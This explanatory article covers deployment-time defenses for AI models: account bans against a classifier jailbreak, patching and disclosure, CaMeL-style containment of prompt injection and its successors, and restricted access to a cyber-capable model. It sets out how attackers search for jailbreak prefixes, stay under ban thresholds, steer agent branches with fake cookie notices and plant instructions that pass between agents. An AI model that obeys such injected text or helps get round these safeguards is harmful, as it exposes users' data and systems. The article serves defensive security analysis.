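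That period can last only until another developer releases an equally capable model with open weights. Attackers can then remove that model's safeguards with little effort, so it no longer matters how many hours the original model would have resisted. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a 2026 comparison of cyber skills, in which the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

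## Limiting attempts and damage after release

A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every query an attacker sends, so it can cap the attacker's budget, which its tests had to leave open. It can limit how many queries an account may send, check who opens accounts, ban misused accounts and look for patterns across many requests. It can also limit what the model can do when an attack succeeds.

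### Rate limits, bans and pattern review

The 660,000-query jailbreak developed by the UK AI Security Institute shows the value of such caps. It targets a classifier that blocks harmful requests, searching for a prefix that makes the classifier pass whatever text follows. The attacker learns only whether the classifier blocked each query, so if it blocks them all, the attacker cannot tell whether a change to the prefix helped. The attack therefore scrambles the harmful question until the classifier blocks it with some prefixes and passes it with others. It then uses these borderline cases to improve the prefix while gradually restoring the question.

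An attacker who learns from flags cannot avoid triggering them. The institute expects that repeated flags would get an ordinary account banned.

Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier flags half of the queries and the operator bans an account after 50 flags. Each account then lasts for 100 queries. With $Q$ queries, a flagged share $f$ and a ban after $b$ flags, the attacker needs

$$\frac{Qf}{b} = \frac{660{,}000 \times 0.5}{50} = 6{,}600 \text{ accounts.}$$

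At an assumed $10 each, 6,600 accounts would cost $66,000, or 200 times the $330 that the queries cost. A rate limit alone is a much weaker defense. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, an attack that would take one account 660 days would take 66 accounts only ten.

Strict bans also affect honest users. If the classifier wrongly flags one message in 200, someone who sends 100 messages a day reaches 50 flags in 100 days. The operator could ban only accounts with 50 flags in one week, but an attacker could stop at 49 flags and wait for the next week. The attack would then take about 6,700 account-weeks, or more than a year with 100 accounts.

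Reviewing many requests together can catch an attacker who stays within every per-account limit. Thousands of prompts that share most of their opening text and end in half-scrambled questions look like a search for a working attack, even if each looks harmless alone. The institute recommends this monitoring because it doubts that better classifiers would stop the attack if they examined only one exchange at a time.

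Attackers can get around the caps by spreading queries over the accounts of many willing people, or by routing them through a business account that the operator is reluctant to cut off because it has thousands of legitimate users. Identity checks make accounts more expensive, but a stolen identity may pass them. If the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, the attacker can run the model privately, with no operator counting the queries.

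Prompt injection weakens caps on attempts in another way. An attacker can test emails on their own copy of the same assistant, then send the victim only the version that worked. Limiting how many emails the victim's assistant reads from strangers does not limit this testing, so the operator has to look for the testing in the attacker's own account.

### Patches, bounties and disclosure

When a defender learns of a jailbreak, the quickest patch is to block that particular text, but the attacker can then run the search again. Under the assumed ban rule, each new run uses up another 6,600 accounts, so patches are more useful to an operator who also bans accounts. A patch against the method itself would last longer, but the institute describes its attack as a general algorithm, not a single flaw that a developer can fix.

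Developers learn of some attacks through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses privately. Anthropic confirmed that the institute's attack would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. A bounty attracts only people who prefer the reward to what an attacker would pay. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of robustness unless skilled people have seriously tried to claim it.

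Whoever finds an attack also has to decide when to publish it. Publishing immediately gives attackers a head start, but never publishing leaves other developers unprepared. The institute told Anthropic and OpenAI first, and both companies built specific countermeasures before the institute published the general idea.

### When a robustness claim expires

A test result applies to one version of a system and the attacks available at the time. Attack tools improve, and AI systems help people write and run them. The institute reports that random search failed completely even against basic classifiers, while its new method beat two of the strongest classifiers in use.

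A developer can turn an assumption about this progress into an expiry date. If breaking the system took $E_0$ hours of expert work in the test, the least acceptable effort is $E_{\min}$, and better tools halve the effort every $h$ months, the claim lasts

$$t = h\log_2\frac{E_0}{E_{\min}}.$$

With 40 hours measured, 10 hours required and an assumed halving time of six months, it expires after a year. The halving time is a guess, and one publication could end the claim overnight. The date should therefore be the latest time for a new test, and certain events should trigger one sooner:

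- The developer changes the model, its instructions or its safeguards.
- The operator gives an agent a new tool, a new source of data or another agent to work with.
- Someone reports or publishes a new method of attack.
- Attackers gain access to a more capable model that can help them.
- Monitoring, a bounty report or an incident reveals an attack that the tests missed.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 followed part of this pattern. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new automated attacks with its latest attacking models. Repeating old jailbreaks checks that known weaknesses remain closed, but finding unknown ones requires new attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a team on call around the clock to investigate new findings.

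### How CaMeL contains a fooled model

Capping attempts and releasing patches reduce the number of successful attacks. Developers can also design a system so that a successful attack achieves little. An assistant that can read email but has no tool for sending anything cannot forward a file, even if an attacker persuades it to try.

Most useful assistants need to act as well as read. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two language models. A privileged model plans the actions from the user's request, without access to emails or web pages. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that untrusted material. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere identified a gap in this design and closed it with a system called CaMeL.

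Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program that fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
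2. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the address is on the user's trusted list, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

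A hidden instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox to an attacker would fail because the program has no step for that and the quarantined model cannot add one. The instruction might still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which the two-model design did not prevent. CaMeL's tags, called capabilities, record where each value came from and who may read it, so the policy can stop the message.

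Control-flow integrity is the guarantee that untrusted text cannot add steps to the program. Much like parameterised queries in a database, it keeps commands separate from data, and this separation is enforced outside the language model. The guarantee holds however many emails the attacker sends, provided that the interpreter works correctly and the tags are right.

### Benchmark results and lost usefulness

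Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the simulated office and travel tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no injection within its threat model succeeded (reported in Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

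*SecureClaw* (2026) independently reran the test with adapted code and also found no successes in 629 attacks, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Differences in setup may explain part of the gap. CaMeL's privileged model must write its program before seeing any tool's output, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns, which AgentDojo does not supply by default.

AgentDojo also suits CaMeL, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks that all require this. In every one, the agent also meets a helpful instruction from outside, such as a prompt to log in before checkout. CaMeL's usefulness fell severely on these tasks, so someone who wants an assistant to explore an unfamiliar website gives up much more than the seven percentage points in the original result.

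These experiments used attacks fixed in advance, which is a weak test, as the results for the earlier defences show. Nasr and colleagues did not test their adaptive attacks on systems of this type. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a related defence that checks each tool call against a set of rules. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the fixed attack, but they used one small model and concede that their attack may have been weak. They also build security tools of this kind. The main reason to trust CaMeL against an adaptive attacker is therefore its design, and the benchmark scores add little evidence.

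### Successors to CaMeL in 2026

#### Agents that operate a computer

An agent that clicks through websites normally looks at the screen before each action, but CaMeL's planner is not allowed to. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for everything it might meet, such as a cookie notice or a page that fails to load. An average program had 213 lines and about 40 branches. The system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%.

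An attacker cannot add a step to such a program but can influence which branch it takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. When the program reached its step for closing such notices, the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Checking the screenshot against the page's code, or asking a second model, did not reliably stop these attacks.

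*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which checks the requests that an agent's actions send to websites and tools. COBRA cannot interpret the meaning of free text, and it cannot control programs that communicate in other ways.

#### Several agents working together

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that agents protected separately by CaMeL can be insecure together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator's planner never saw that instruction, but its program pasted the summary into a request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the attacker.

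Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the remedy. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so the attacks were weak by 2026 standards.

On a separate set of professional tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and adding the remedy lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points, which suggests that better planners reduce the loss.

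#### Checks and proofs before the agent runs

The original CaMeL's interpreter checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant action. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it runs. If a company forbids disconnecting a computer without approval, the system looks for any path through the program that would do so. If it finds one, it shows the path to the planner, which can repair the program. The check treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe programs.

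Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved a guarantee for an even simpler design and checked the proof by computer. For example, Alice asks her agent, which already has her account number, to summarise an email. The email tells the agent to open a web address containing that number, which would send it to the attacker. Software outside the model prevents this by withdrawing the agent's web access as soon as the agent reads the email.

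Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they could not learn from the imaginary one. Under the theorem, this holds if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the software has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could use. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single action, that secrets do not affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

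The drawback is that an agent asked to reply to the email can no longer do so. Software that blocks every action would also satisfy the definition, just as a constant classifier satisfies a robustness certificate.

### Harms outside the guarantee

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. The table lists what an attacker can still do under CaMeL or a similar design.

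| Outside the guarantee | Example |
|---|---|
| Misleading text | A poisoned document produces a false summary, and the user acts on it |
| Steering between planned steps | A fake cookie notice sends the agent to the attacker's website |
| Side channels | The program stops with an error only when a private value meets some condition, and the attacker notices |
| Wrong labels | The user pastes text from an attacker's page into a request, and the system treats it as trusted |
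| Mistaken approval | A user who sees many warnings approves a message to the attacker |
| Faulty policies or plans | A policy permits an action that it should have blocked |
| A malicious user | The user asks for help with a cyber attack |

Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem is handling tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the action. If a user says, "Read this email and add any meeting to my calendar", the email must be able to change the calendar. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the change, but people who get such requests all day tend to stop reading them. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

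Dongol's proof covers only leaks of information, so it doesn't cover an injection that makes the agent delete a file without revealing anything. It also excludes tools whose answers depend on the agent's question, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

### Restricting who gets access

CaMeL treats the user's requests as trusted, so it cannot stop a user who wants help with a cyber attack. A developer that does not trust its other safeguards enough can limit the dangerous capability to people it has vetted. OpenAI did this with Astra, the first model it classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

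Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general version reviews code for security flaws and repairs them, but refuses requests such as writing a program that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Only a small group of testers initially received the advanced features. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive work. It had taken a similar approach with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions for security work. The programme for that model grew to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog.

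OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for general release, and the restriction adds further protection. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would be far too many if refusals were the only protection, but OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring. It applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky and reviews their activity across conversations.

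Restricted access protects best when the public version lacks the capability altogether. OpenAI describes the limits on general users as refusals, classifiers and monitoring, so an attacker who got past all of them could presumably still reach much of what the testers use. OpenAI also expects the limits to slow or stop some legitimate security work, at least at first.

Vetting moves part of the risk to the approved accounts. Someone who steals a tester's login faces weaker refusals than an ordinary user does, and each new member of the programme adds another login to steal. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders cannot judge how well those organisations guard their accounts, though a published list would show attackers which ones to target.
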